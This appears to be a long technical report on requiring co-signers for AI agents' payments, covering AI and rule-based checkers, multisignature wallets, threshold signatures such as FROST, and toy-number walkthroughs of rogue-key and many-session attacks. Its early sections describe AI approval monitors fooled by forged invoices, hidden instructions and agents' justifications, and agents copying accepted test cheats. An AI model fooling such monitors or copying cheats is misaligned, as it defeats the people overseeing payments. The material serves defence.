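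The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents were writing code, so the results are only indirect evidence that AI checkers would copy approvals in the same way.

The precaution is easy to take, though. The payment service can send each checker the request and the evidence but hide the other checkers' verdicts until all have answered. It should also keep past approvals out of an AI checker's instructions, since the checker could take a fraudulent change of bank details among them as an example to follow.

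### Fixed rules, AI models and people

A checker that works differently from the others can help more than another good checker of the same kind. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules and several AI judges on 560 agent actions that a gate should block.

| Co-signers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
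| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

On their own, the fixed rules performed slightly worse than the second judge, but they were much more useful as a partner. Yang found no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but there was too little data to show that the errors were independent.

Fixed rules cover only the actions their writers anticipated. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud administration. Yang also did not include an attacker who studies the rules and writes a request to get past them.

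Yang's results also depend on what happens when a checker refers a request to a person. One checker missed 1.4% of harmful actions if every referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. A company that buys a checker based on the 1.4% figure needs someone to review the referrals.

Each checker also needs different evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) studied a task very close to the manufacturer's. Four small AI models each checked supplier payments against three sources, one at a time: the invoice email, the company's own supplier record and the supplier's web portal. This made twelve checkers. Attacks that reliably won approval for a fraud came through one source and fooled only the checkers that read it. Attacks that got good payments refused affected more checkers, because they used the agent's written justification, which all twelve read.

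A threshold has to withstand both kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker can fool at most $a$ of $n$ checkers into approving a bad request, and at most $r$ into refusing a good one. The threshold $k$ must be higher than $a$, but the checkers that still approve the good request must be able to reach it:

$$a < k \leq n - r.$$

Such a threshold exists only if $a + r$ is less than $n$. If three checkers all read the same forged invoice, $a$ can be 3, so no threshold is safe.

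Zanolini therefore counted sources instead of votes, requiring approvals from checkers that had between them read at least two different sources. This rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and refused 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. However, one attack made so many checkers refuse that those still approving had all read the same source, and no rule for the twelve checkers could then be both safe and usable. Adding a checker whose fixed rules no text can change solved this problem for every attack Zanolini measured. Hiding the agent's justification from the checkers also removed nearly all the wrongful refusals that the justification had caused.

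Even a good fixed-rule checker has little evidence for judging whether a change to a supplier's bank details is genuine. The new account number isn't in the company's records, so comparing it with the supplier's history will flag genuine and fraudulent changes alike. Somebody has to get new evidence, for example by phoning the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived.

| Co-signer | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
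|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Wrong account numbers, unknown payees, totals over a cap | Anything nobody wrote a rule for, and forged entries in the records they use |
| AI model | Unusual orders, explanations that don't fit the evidence | Requests that fool similar models, and instructions hidden in what it reads |
| Person | Facts outside the records, such as what the supplier says on the phone | Details lost to haste or habit, and convincing forgeries |

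People are also slow, and Safe warns that collecting their approvals can take minutes or hours. That is tolerable for a change of bank details but less so for 400 payments a week. But people's errors may be more independent than those of AI models, provided they don't rely on each other's signatures.

Commercial co-signers already combine these strengths. Blockaid's *Introducing Recommended Policies for Cosigner* describes a program that simulates a cryptocurrency transaction and signs only if fixed rules allow it. An AI model drafts additional rules from the account's history, and a person must approve them before they take effect. Changes to ownership or administrator rights go to manual review, whatever rules the model drafts. This description comes from the vendor and gives no error rates.

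The manufacturer could reasonably require a fixed-rule checker and one finance officer to co-sign for large payments, and the same checker and both officers to co-sign for bank details. Under the stricter rule, one officer's absence blocks approval. If each officer is independently available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. If the company trains a third person with the same availability and accepts any two of the three, enough signers are available 97% of the time.

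### Laws that require two people

Requiring two people to approve an action is an old precaution. Schrock's examples are the release of nuclear weapons, large treasury transfers and changes to the credentials of live computer systems. The EU's AI Act requires it for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

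The article's two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The requirement applies from 2 December 2027, under an amendment of 8 July 2026 published on EUR-Lex. Systems already on the market by then must meet it only if their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

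The Act is less strict than Schrock's draft about who the two people may be. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system. Schrock would not let the person who made a request approve it. Article 14 doesn't require cryptographic signatures, but an organisation that used them would have to define its quorum by role. A flat 2-of-3 quorum that included an automated checker would let one person and the checker confirm a match, which the Act does not allow.

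## Collecting separate signatures with multisignature schemes

Once the manufacturer decides who must agree, it can give each signer a separate key and have the payment service count the signatures. This is the simplest kind of multisignature, or multisig, and it needs only the ordinary signatures described earlier.

### Counting signatures step by step

Suppose the agent wants to change the bank account of supplier 118.

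1. The agent writes the request in the agreed format, with the supplier, the old account, the new account and a request number, 52, that nobody has used before. It signs the action hash and sends the request to the payment service.
2. The service puts the request in a queue for the checker and the two finance officers, P and Q.
3. Each co-signer examines the full request. If the co-signer agrees, its own software computes the action hash from that request and signs it. A co-signer that simply signed a hash supplied by the agent might be approving a different account number.
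4. The service computes the hash of the change it is about to make. It discards any signature that doesn't match the hash, comes from a key that isn't on its list, or comes from a key it has already counted.
5. If the remaining signatures meet the quorum, the service marks number 52 as used and changes the account.

The quorum here is the agent, the checker and one person. Suppose the service receives five signatures:

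| Signer | What the signature covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Request 52 | Counts |
| Checker | Request 52 | Counts |
| Checker | Request 52 again | Discarded, because this key has already counted |
| P | An earlier version with another account number | Discarded, because the hash differs |
| A finance officer who has left | Request 52 | Discarded, because the key is no longer on the list |

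All five signatures are genuine, but only two count, so the service waits for P or Q.

### Safe's wallet for AI agents

Safe publishes a wallet that does this counting on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The wallet is a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger and can hold money, so it is both the account and the verifier. The contract stores a threshold and a list of owners, which are the keys that may sign.

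In the setup for AI agents, the agent is one of the owners. It assembles a transaction, signs its hash and sends the transaction and signature to an online queue. The other owners see the transaction in their wallet app, where they can sign or execute it. Safe recommends thresholds of 2 of 3, 3 of 5 or 5 of 7, so that the account still works if someone loses a key.

The contract checks each transaction itself rather than relying on the queue. According to Safe, it computes the hash from the submitted details, confirms that each signer is a current owner, checks the signatures and compares their number with the threshold, then executes or cancels the transaction. A compromised queue couldn't release money without the owners' signatures, but it could mislead the people who read it. The Bybit theft showed that misleading signers can be enough to steal money.

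In *Safe*, by George and Meissner, the contract hashes the recipient, the amount, any attached instructions, the type of operation and the fee settings. The hash also covers the account's address and an identifier for the blockchain, so nobody can reuse an approval on another account. It includes a counter that goes up by one with each transaction, so a set of signatures works only once. (Safe calls this counter a nonce, but it is public and unrelated to the secret nonce in a Schnorr signature.) To stop one owner from counting twice, the contract requires the signatures in ascending order of the owners' addresses. A repeated address breaks the order, so the contract refuses the transaction.

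The counter also forces transactions to run in sequence. Signatures on transaction 8 are valid only when the counter reaches 8, so if the finance staff are still unsure about transaction 7, all later transactions wait. The staff can unblock them by approving a different transaction as number 7. An agent that makes 400 payments a week would run into this delay often.

A more serious problem is that the same threshold applies to payments and to changes in the list of owners. With a 2-of-3 threshold, the agent and one deceived person can add a thief's key or lower the threshold to one. The manufacturer wants its strictest quorum for such changes, so it could attach a guard, an extra contract that checks each transaction before and after execution. The guard would refuse these changes unless more owners had signed.

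Enabling a module changes the account's controls, so it needs similar care. A module is another contract that the owners allow to make transactions through the account, and Safe warns that these transactions bypass the check on the owners' signatures.

In Safe's sample code, the agent creates the account and enters the addresses of the two human owners. A person should do this instead, or at least check the owners and the threshold before putting money in. Otherwise, a misled agent could create an account in which all three keys belong to a thief.

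Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* gives keys to two agents and two people and accepts any two signatures, so the two agents can spend money without either person's approval. In the sample code, the second agent takes the first pending transaction and executes it, and a comment marks where the agent "could check this transaction". Gnosis' *Safe Watch Agent* is an AI checker that joins a wallet as an owner, signs transactions it considers safe, and submits a rejection for those it considers malicious.

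Safe counts all owners equally, but the manufacturer can still require signatures from particular roles. This is possible because a contract can also be an owner, as Safe explains in its description of signature types. P and Q could own an inner account with a threshold of one. The agent, the checker and the inner account could then own an outer account with a threshold of three, so spending from it would require the agent, the checker and either P or Q. But the outer account has no spare signer, so if the agent's key is lost, nobody can approve a replacement unless the manufacturer arranged another route in advance.

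### An approval record outside blockchains

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft, the individual proposal that pairs each role with a named approver, applies similar checks to actions outside a blockchain. Its sample policy requires signatures from a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general, in that order and within 900 seconds. Each approver signs a record that contains the action hash, the approver's identity, the time and a hash of the policy. If the company changes the policy while a request is pending, signatures collected under the old policy don't count.

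The payment service must not accept whatever policy comes with the signatures, because a thief could then submit one that required only a signature from the thief's own key.

The draft requires the coordinating software to check each signature when it arrives and reject any that covers the wrong action, comes from the wrong person or arrives too late. The service that will perform the action must then repeat all the checks, since the coordinator might be dishonest. The service refuses the action if any signature in the final set is invalid, so without the coordinator's check, anyone who could slip a bad signature into the set could block a genuine payment.

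An approver can also sign a refusal, which is final for that request. Under Kumaresan's *counter-sign* draft, the coordinating service signs a record when nobody answers in time, so an auditor can tell a refusal from a missed deadline.

Schrock's quorum consists only of people, so the manufacturer would check the agent's and the checker's signatures separately. The draft allows this because Schrock treats a complete quorum as evidence of approval and leaves the final decision to the service.

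Earlier versions of the draft didn't reliably establish the order of approvals. Each approver signed a record that included a hash of the previous approver's record, but the hash left out the previous approver's signature. Someone could therefore prepare all the records beforehand, collect the signatures in reverse and present them as if the approvers had signed in the right order. In the September 2026 version, each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's completed record, including the signature, so the hash can't be computed until the previous approver has signed. This change still doesn't prove when anyone signed, or that the second approver read what the first had approved.

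When a high-value request goes to approvers in a fixed order, Schrock recommends showing each one the earlier decisions. This makes it harder for a dishonest coordinator to give approvers different accounts, but it also makes it easier for the second officer to rely on the first. The manufacturer could show Q the facts that P gathered, such as the record of a phone call to the supplier, but hide P's verdict, as it does between checkers.

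The evidence that the draft works is still limited. Programs in JavaScript, Python and Go give the same results on a shared set of test cases, but the same team wrote all three, and Schrock does not claim a formal proof for the new way of recording order.

### Combining several signatures into one

On a public blockchain, users pay for the space and computation that a transaction uses, so extra signatures cost money. Cryptographers have therefore designed multisignatures in which several signers produce one short signature.

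The Schnorr signature can be extended in this way using the small group from the first section, with $g = 64$ and multiplication modulo 103. Finance officer P has private key 7 and public key 34. The agent has private key 5 and public key $64^5 = 93$. Multiplying the public keys gives a combined key:

$$34 \cdot 93 = 72 = 64^{12}.$$

Its private exponent is $7 + 5 = 12$, but neither signer has to know that number. They sign as follows:

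1. P picks the nonce 8 and sends $64^8 = 13$. The agent picks 3 and sends $64^3 = 9$. The product is $R = 13 \cdot 9 = 14$.
2. Both hash $R$, the combined key and the message to get the challenge. Suppose $c = 4$.
3. P computes $8 + 4 \cdot 7 = 36$, which is 2 modulo 17. The agent computes $3 + 4 \cdot 5 = 23$, which is 6.
4. They add the results to get $z = 8$. The joint signature is $(14, 8)$.

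The verifier runs the usual Schnorr check with the combined key. The left side is $64^8 = 13$, and the right side is $14 \cdot 72^4 = 14 \cdot 23$, which is also 13. The verifier needs no new software and can't tell that two parties signed.

This simple version is not safe to use. *MuSig2* (Nick, Ruffing and Seurin) describes a scheme that keeps the same final check but fixes the two weaknesses explained below. Its specification, *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022), has the status "Deployed" among Bitcoin's technical proposals. Every signer whose key went into the combined key must take part, so MuSig2 alone can't provide a 2-of-3 rule.

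BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, are easier to combine because they use no nonces. The signer hashes the message to a group element $h$ and raises $h$ to the power of the private key. With the keys above, P's signature is $h^7$ and the agent's is $h^5$. Their product is $h^{12}$, which is a valid signature under the combined key $64^{12}$.

The verifier has to confirm that $h$ and $g$ have been raised to the same exponent without learning the exponent. It does this with a pairing, a function $e$ of two group elements for which $e(g^a, h) = e(g, h^a)$. For a signature $\sigma$ and a combined key $PK$, it checks that

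$$e(g, \sigma) = e(PK, h).$$

Certain elliptic curves have suitable pairings. The check takes two pairing calculations, however many people signed.

BLS signers don't have to be online together. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) point out in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* that anyone can multiply BLS signatures together long after the signers have gone offline, whereas Schnorr signers must exchange messages while they sign. BLS would suit a finance officer who approves a request hours after the checker. The general specification, *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in July 2026.

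### The rogue-key attack

In the simple version, an attacker can choose a public key that cancels out someone else's. Suppose P has announced the public key 34, and a thief controls the agent when it registers its key. The thief picks the private key 4, whose honest public key would be $64^4 = 61$. Instead of announcing 61, the thief divides it by P's key and announces the result:

$$61 / 34 = 64^{4-7} = 64^{-3} = 64^{14} = 23.$$

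The service multiplies the two announced keys to get the combined key:

$$34 \cdot 23 = 782 = 61 = 64^4 \pmod{103}.$$

P's key has cancelled out, and the thief knows the private exponent, 4, of the key that remains. To forge a joint approval, the thief picks the nonce 2, which gives $R = 79$. If the challenge is 5, then $z = 2 + 5 \cdot 4 = 22$, which is 5 modulo 17. The check passes, because $64^5 = 93$ and $79 \cdot 61^5 = 79 \cdot 9 = 93$. According to the service's records, P and the agent both approved the request, though P never saw it.

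The same attack works with BLS, where the thief's forgery is $h^4$. It fails against a service that counts separate signatures, because the thief would still need a signature that verifies under P's key alone.

One defence is to raise each public key to its own coefficient before multiplying. MuSig2 computes each signer's coefficient by hashing the full list of public keys together with that signer's key. Suppose the list (34, 23) gives the coefficients 5 and 3. The combined key is then

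$$34^5 \cdot 23^3 = 64 \cdot 13 = 8.$$

In exponents, this is $5 \cdot 7 + 3 \cdot (4 - 7) = 12 + 2 \cdot 7$. P's private key, 7, no longer cancels, so the thief's private key isn't enough to sign. The thief could look for another public key that cancels P's under the coefficients 5 and 3, but announcing it would change the list and therefore both coefficients. The thief would soon succeed by luck in a group this small, but the chance is negligible in a group of the size used in practice. Boneh and colleagues use the same defence for BLS.

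The other defence is a proof of possession, in which each signer proves at registration that it knows the private key behind its public key. The thief can't do this for the public key 23, because the matching private key is $4 - 7$ and the thief doesn't know P's private key, 7. (In the toy group, anyone can find the matching private key, 14, in the list of powers.) Kumaresan's draft requires this proof whenever someone enrols a key. Nick and colleagues prefer coefficients because proofs make keys harder to manage and don't fit widely used key formats.

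A proof of possession must cover the public key. Least Authority's *BLS Signatures Crate Security Audit Report* (2026) examined BLS code for the Solana blockchain that let signers prove possession by signing a text chosen by the application. If that text is the same for everyone and hashes to $h$, P's published proof is $h^7$. The thief can then compute $h^4 / h^7 = h^{4-7}$, which is the proof that the owner of 23 would give. The thief doesn't need P's private key because P's proof already provides $h^7$. The auditors rated the flaw high in severity, although only tests in the repository used the unsafe option. The developers fixed it by including the public key in the hash.

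### Why early two-round schemes failed

In the original MuSig, signing took three rounds. The signers first exchanged hashes of their public nonces, then the public nonces themselves, then their parts of the signature. The first round stopped anyone from choosing a nonce after seeing everyone else's. Several schemes left out this round to save time, and Manu Drijvers and colleagues later showed that an attacker could break those schemes by opening many signing sessions at once.

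Suppose P, with private key $x$, takes part in many sessions. Leaving out the coefficients, P's answer in session $k$ is $z_k = r_k + c_k x$. Adding the answers gives

$$\sum z_k = \sum r_k + \Big(\sum c_k\Big)\,x.$$

The attacker sees P's public nonces first and can then influence each challenge $c_k$ by choosing its own nonces. If the challenges add up to the challenge for some other message, the sum of P's answers is P's half of a signature on that message, even if P approved only harmless requests. Nick and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about $2^{39}$ steps with 128 open sessions in a group of the size Bitcoin uses, which is practical on an ordinary computer. A later attack needs slightly more than 256 sessions and almost no computing time.

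In MuSig2, each signer sends two public nonces, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and signs as if its nonce were $R_1 \cdot R_2^b$. The exponent $b$ is a hash of everyone's nonces, the combined key and the message. Each time the attacker changes its own nonces to adjust a challenge, $b$ changes too, which changes P's effective nonce and therefore the challenge the attacker was trying to match.

This attack suits a compromised agent, which could easily submit 128 small payments at once to a checker that signs automatically. A company that wants combined signatures should therefore use a tested implementation of a current scheme rather than write its own.

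MuSig2 signers also need good random numbers. Nick and colleagues forbid computing the nonce from the request alone. If the checker did that, a compromised agent could submit the same request twice with different nonces of its own. The challenge would change while the checker's nonce stayed the same, and the agent could compute the checker's private key with the subtraction shown in the first section.

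### What multisig gives and what it costs

| | Separate signatures | MuSig2 | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature data | Grows with each signer | One signature | One signature |
| Signers exchange messages while signing | No | Yes, in two rounds | No |
| Verifier needs | A list of keys and code to count | An ordinary Schnorr check | A pairing check |
| Quorum | Any rule the verifier can apply | Everyone in the combined key | Everyone in the combined key |
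| Signature shows who signed | Yes | No | Only if the verifier knows which keys went in |

If a fraudulent change goes through, the manufacturer can tell from separate signatures whom to ask and which key to replace. MuSig2 hides this information by design. Logging the signers' partial signatures doesn't make up for this because, as Nick and colleagues warn, someone can forge a partial signature without the signer's private key. The finished signature does show that every key in the group took part.

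Replacing a key is also easier when the keys stay separate. Safe's swapOwner function replaces one owner's key while the other owners keep theirs. In a combined scheme, replacing one signer's key changes the combined key, so every verifier that stores the old one needs an update.

Rules based on signers' roles are simplest to enforce with separate signatures, because the verifier can look up each key's role. Combined keys also work if the verifier stores one for each permitted group. The manufacturer's rule permits only two groups, so it needs two combined keys, but a rule that accepts any 10 of 20 signers would need 184,756. For a moderate number of groups, Boneh and colleagues suggest storing a single short hash of the whole list of combined keys. The signers then present their combined key with a proof that it is on the list.

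The visible record is a disadvantage on a public blockchain. Anyone can read the owners' addresses and the threshold of a Safe account, so a thief can learn how many keys to steal and may be able to work out who holds them. A MuSig2 account looks the same as an account with one owner.

Separate signatures also take more space than a combined one. Each takes at least 65 bytes in Safe, so three take at least 195, compared with 64 for one Schnorr signature made jointly by any number of signers. The extra bytes raise every fee on a public blockchain, but they hardly matter on the manufacturer's own payment service, where three signatures on each of 400 payments would take up about 78 kilobytes a week. The manufacturer has little reason to combine signatures there, and doing so would lose the record of who approved what.

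The larger drawback is that the verifier must support the scheme. The manufacturer can program its payment service to count signatures, but it can't make its bank do the same. If the bank accepts a single credential, the payment service has to hold that credential, and a thief who takes over the service can pay anyone without any co-signatures.

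## Splitting one signing key with threshold signatures

A threshold signature suits a bank that accepts only one signature. Each signer holds a key share, a piece of the private key that can't produce a signature unless enough other signers use theirs too, so no machine has to hold the whole key. Together the signers produce one ordinary signature, which the bank checks as usual.

Suppose the bank accepts Schnorr signatures and the manufacturer wants any two of the agent, P and Q to be able to sign.

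### Splitting a key into shares

Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. To split the private key 7 from the first section, pick a random slope, here 3, and work modulo 17:

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x.$$

The key is $f(0)$. The agent receives $f(1) = 10$, P receives $f(2) = 13$ and Q receives $f(3) = 16$.

The agent's share reveals nothing about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope and all the slopes were equally likely. For example, a line through the agent's point would have slope 10 if the key were 0 and slope 9 if it were 1. A thief who stole the share couldn't work out the key from it with any amount of computing power, but could still attack the public key by solving the discrete logarithm problem.

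Any two holders have enough information to find the key. They multiply each share by a number called its Lagrange weight and add the results. The agent's weight, when it works with Q, is Q's position divided by the difference between the two positions, and Q's weight follows the same pattern:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{3}{3-1} = 10, \qquad \lambda_3 = \frac{1}{1-3} = 8.$$

Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because $2 \cdot 9 = 18 \equiv 1$. So $3/2$ becomes $3 \cdot 9 = 27 \equiv 10$, and $-1/2$ becomes $-9 \equiv 8$. The weighted sum is $10 \cdot 10 + 8 \cdot 16 = 228$, which is 7 modulo 17.

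The weights depend only on who takes part, so they don't need to be secret. If P and Q work together instead, their weights are 3 and 15. For a threshold of three, the method uses a parabola rather than a line. In general, a threshold of $t$ needs a polynomial of degree $t - 1$.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

If the agent and Q combined their shares on one machine, that machine would have the whole key and could keep it. They can avoid this by putting the weights into the Schnorr equation:

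1. The agent picks the nonce 2 and sends $64^2 = 79$. Q picks 6 and sends $64^6 = 81$. The product modulo 103 is $R = 13$.
2. Both hash $R$, the public key 34 and the message to get the challenge. Suppose $c = 4$.
3. The agent computes $2 + 4 \cdot 10 \cdot 10 = 402$, which is 11 modulo 17. Q computes $6 + 4 \cdot 8 \cdot 16 = 518$, which is 8.
4. They add these partial answers to get $z = 19$, which is 2.

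The joint signature is $(13, 2)$, the same one a single signer made with the whole key in the first section, so the verifier cannot tell that two parties made it. Neither party learned the other's share, because each partial answer contains a secret nonce.

### How FROST works

This simple version is vulnerable to the many-sessions attack that broke the early two-round multisignatures. FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, prevents the attack. Connolly and colleagues published its specification, RFC 9591, in June 2024 as an informational document, not an internet standard.

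A coordinator chooses the signers, passes messages between them and adds up their partial signatures. It holds no secrets, so the payment service could do this job.

In the first round, each signer picks two random nonces, a hiding nonce $d$ and a binding nonce $e$, and sends the public nonces $g^d$ and $g^e$ to the coordinator. To guard against a poor random number generator, the signer's software derives each nonce by hashing 32 fresh random bytes with the key share. This round doesn't involve the message, so Q's phone can complete it before a request arrives.

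In the second round, the coordinator sends each signer the message and the full list of public nonces. The signer confirms that its own are on the list and examines the message. It then computes its binding factor $\rho$, a hash of the group's public key, the message, the whole list and the signer's own number. Its nonce for this signature is $d + \rho e$. The nonces in the example could have come from these values:

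| Signer | Hiding nonce | Binding nonce | Binding factor | Nonce used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4 | 5 | 3 | $4 + 3 \cdot 5 = 19 = 2$ |
| Q | 16 | 12 | 2 | $16 + 2 \cdot 12 = 40 = 6$ |

The signers then compute their partial answers as before:

$$z_i = d_i + \rho_i e_i + c\,\lambda_i\,sk_i.$$

Here $sk_i$ is the signer's key share. Each signer deletes its nonces once it has answered.

The binding factor has the same purpose as the exponent $b$ in MuSig2. If a thief who controls the agent changes the agent's public nonces after seeing Q's, Q's binding factor changes too, say from 2 to 5. Q's nonce becomes $16 + 5 \cdot 12 = 76$, which reduces to 8, so whatever the thief calculated for a nonce of 6 is useless. Connolly and colleagues advise against a faster variant of FROST because it doesn't guarantee that the signers who started a session are the ones who finished it.

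The coordinator adds the partial answers and checks the finished signature. If the check fails, it can find the culprit, because each share has its own public key. The agent's is $64^{10} = 100$, and its partial answer must satisfy

$$g^{z_1} = 79 \cdot 100^{c\lambda_1}.$$

With $z_1 = 11$, the left side is 14. The exponent on the right is $4 \cdot 10 = 40$, which reduces to 6, so the right side is $79 \cdot 8$, which also reduces to 14. If the agent had sent 12 instead, the left side would have been 72, and the coordinator would have known to exclude the agent.

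### What FROST guarantees

FROST meets the standard definition of unforgeability if the shares were generated and distributed securely and the attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold. This holds even if the coordinator is corrupt. With a threshold of two, a thief who has taken over the agent and the payment service can't sign a payment order that neither P nor Q has agreed to sign.

A thief with two shares can recover the signing key and from then on sign alone. For example, the shares of P and Q give $3 \cdot 13 + 15 \cdot 16 = 279$, which is the key, 7, modulo 17.

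FROST does not guarantee a signature, because every signer chosen for a session has to finish it. An agent can therefore block the session by sending bad answers or none. The check on partial answers exposes bad ones, but Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect missing answers. If Q becomes unavailable between the two rounds, the payment service can start a new session with the agent and P. The signers must use new nonces, since reusing one could reveal a key share. For the same reason, a checker that crashes between rounds should discard its nonces instead of restoring them from a backup.

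ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST, automates these restarts. Its coordinator starts another session whenever enough signers have no outstanding responses. With three signers, a threshold of two and one signer who stalls, signing succeeds by the second session, because the stalling signer still hasn't responded in the first and so can't join the second.

### Creating the shares

The simplest way to create shares is to use a trusted dealer, a machine that picks the key, sends out the shares and deletes its own copies. Connolly and colleagues describe this method in an appendix and leave other methods outside the specification, so a buyer needs to ask how a product that uses FROST creates its keys.

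A dishonest dealer could keep the number 7 and sign payments alone for as long as the bank accepted the key. Nobody could detect this from the signatures, since they look the same as joint ones. The dealer could also hand out shares that don't lie on one line, so some pairs of holders couldn't sign.

Paul Feldman's 1987 method catches the bad shares. The dealer publishes $64^7 = 34$ for the key and $64^3 = 9$ for the slope. Q, who received 16 for position 3, checks that

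$$64^{16} = 34 \cdot 9^3.$$

Both sides equal 66. The holders must also confirm that they all received the same published numbers. These checks cannot show that the dealer deleted the key.

Distributed key generation does without the dealer. Each holder picks a random line, sends every holder a point on it, and adds up the points it receives. These three lines produce the shares used above:

| Line picked by | Line | To the agent | To P | To Q | Public number |
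|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $2 + 6x$ | 8 | 14 | 3 | 79 |
| P | $9 + x$ | 10 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Q | $13 + 13x$ | 9 | 5 | 1 | 76 |
| Combined | $7 + 3x$ | 10 | 13 | 16 | 34 |

The public numbers are powers of 64, such as $64^2 = 79$, and their product is the group's public key. Nobody ever computes the private key, $2 + 9 + 13 = 24 = 7$.

The holders still need protection from a participant who chooses its public number after seeing the others, as in the rogue-key attack. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes a similar setup for a different scheme. Each participant must commit to its random numbers before anyone reveals theirs, at least one participant must be honest, and the protocol must check that the shares are consistent.

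If the manufacturer's bank key already sits on a server, splitting it makes that server the dealer, and old backups may still contain the whole key. Generating a new key jointly and asking the bank to register it would be safer.

### Why threshold ECDSA is harder

Many services don't accept Schnorr signatures. Ethereum accounts, for example, use ECDSA, in which part of the signature has the form

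$$s = u\,(h + t\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the private key, $u$ is the inverse of the secret nonce, $h$ comes from the message, and $t$ is a public number that comes from the nonce. In a Schnorr signature, the signers multiply their secrets only by public numbers, so their partial answers simply add up. ECDSA multiplies two secrets, $u$ and $x$. If two signers hold $u_1, x_1$ and $u_2, x_2$, they need

$$(u_1 + u_2)(x_1 + x_2) = u_1x_1 + u_1x_2 + u_2x_1 + u_2x_2.$$

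The first signer can compute $u_1x_1$ alone, but $u_1x_2$ depends on a secret from each signer. One common solution uses Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose $u_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$. The first signer encrypts 3 and sends it. The second multiplies it by 5 without decrypting it, adds a random 6 and returns the result. The first signer decrypts this to get $15 + 6 = 21$, which is 4 modulo 17, and the second keeps $-6$, which is 11 modulo 17. These add up to 15, the product $u_1x_2$, and neither signer has learned the other's number.

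A dishonest signer can send badly formed encryptions and learn something from the replies. The protocols therefore need zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Several widely used programs left out or weakened these proofs.

In August 2023 the cryptocurrency custody company Fireblocks disclosed a set of flaws it named BitForge. One affected implementations of protocols that Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder had published in 2018 and 2020. The protocols use Paillier encryption, in which each signer has a large public number that should be the product of two large primes, but the software didn't check this. A malicious signer could use a number with many small factors and learn the remainder when another signer's secret is divided by each factor. Enough remainders identify the secret. For example, the only number below 35 that leaves 3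 when divided by 5 and 6 when divided by 7 is 13. In the worst cases, 16 signatures exposed the whole key. The fix makes each signer prove that its number has no small factors.

Another BitForge flaw, in a two-party protocol, leaked about one bit of the key each time the software continued after a failed signing attempt. The protocol's designer had told implementers to stop after such a failure. The attack depended on automatic retries, which are harmless in FROST when each retry uses fresh nonces.

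The security firm Verichains disclosed the TSSHOCK attacks the same month. Some programs joined several numbers into one string before hashing them for a proof, so different lists could produce the same string, just as 1 and 23 produce the same digits as 12 and 3. Others used too few rounds of a proof in which a cheater has a one-in-two chance of passing each round. Cheating is infeasible with 128 rounds, but with 30 it takes only about a billion tries, which a computer can make without contacting anyone. According to Verichains, one malicious signer could recover the whole key in one or two signing sessions. Developers fixed the flaws by recording each number's length before hashing and by restoring the missing rounds.

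These attacks needed only one corrupt signer, which a threshold of two should withstand. A company that can choose should prefer FROST to threshold ECDSA, and one that must use ECDSA should look for a recent independent audit that covers these proofs.

### Standards in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet standardised any threshold signature scheme. In January 2026 it asked cryptographers to submit designs, working code and test results for public review. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the aim as building a body of reference material that could support later recommendations. A threshold version of a signature scheme that NIST already specifies must produce signatures that an ordinary verifier accepts.

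Teams first had to present a preview of their plans. NIST received 26 previews in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third. The previews include FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA, and schemes for other tasks such as encryption. The third round of talks ended on 13 October 2026. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October, but NIST later said it would confirm the dates only after the third round. Brandão and Peralta expected a first report around 2027, so a company buying now can't wait for an official choice.

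They also warn that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures, including ECDSA and the Schnorr-like EdDSA, by 2035. These signatures could still be combined with a quantum-resistant one, so that the combination stays secure if either one does.

### Threshold versions of ML-DSA

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is the most developed quantum-resistant option for threshold signing. Its basic equation resembles Schnorr's, but its numbers must stay small, which can reveal the secret. Suppose a signer adds a secret between $-2$ and 2 to a random mask between $-10$ and 10. If the result is 12, the secret must be 2. The signer therefore publishes the result only if it lies between $-8$ and 8, where each result is equally likely whatever the secret. Otherwise it starts again with a new mask.

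A single signer can run this test easily. In a threshold scheme, one of the ML-DSA tests involves a secret that no signer has in full, so the signers may have to run that test jointly on every attempt. The designs below make different compromises. The round counts come from *TALUS* (2026), in which Kao and Chang compare their own scheme with its rivals.

| Scheme | Rounds of messages while signing | Number of signers | Main cost or condition |
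|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | 3 per attempt | At least up to 6 | Each signer holds several pieces of the key |
| Quorus | 16 to 29 | Many | Most signers must be honest |
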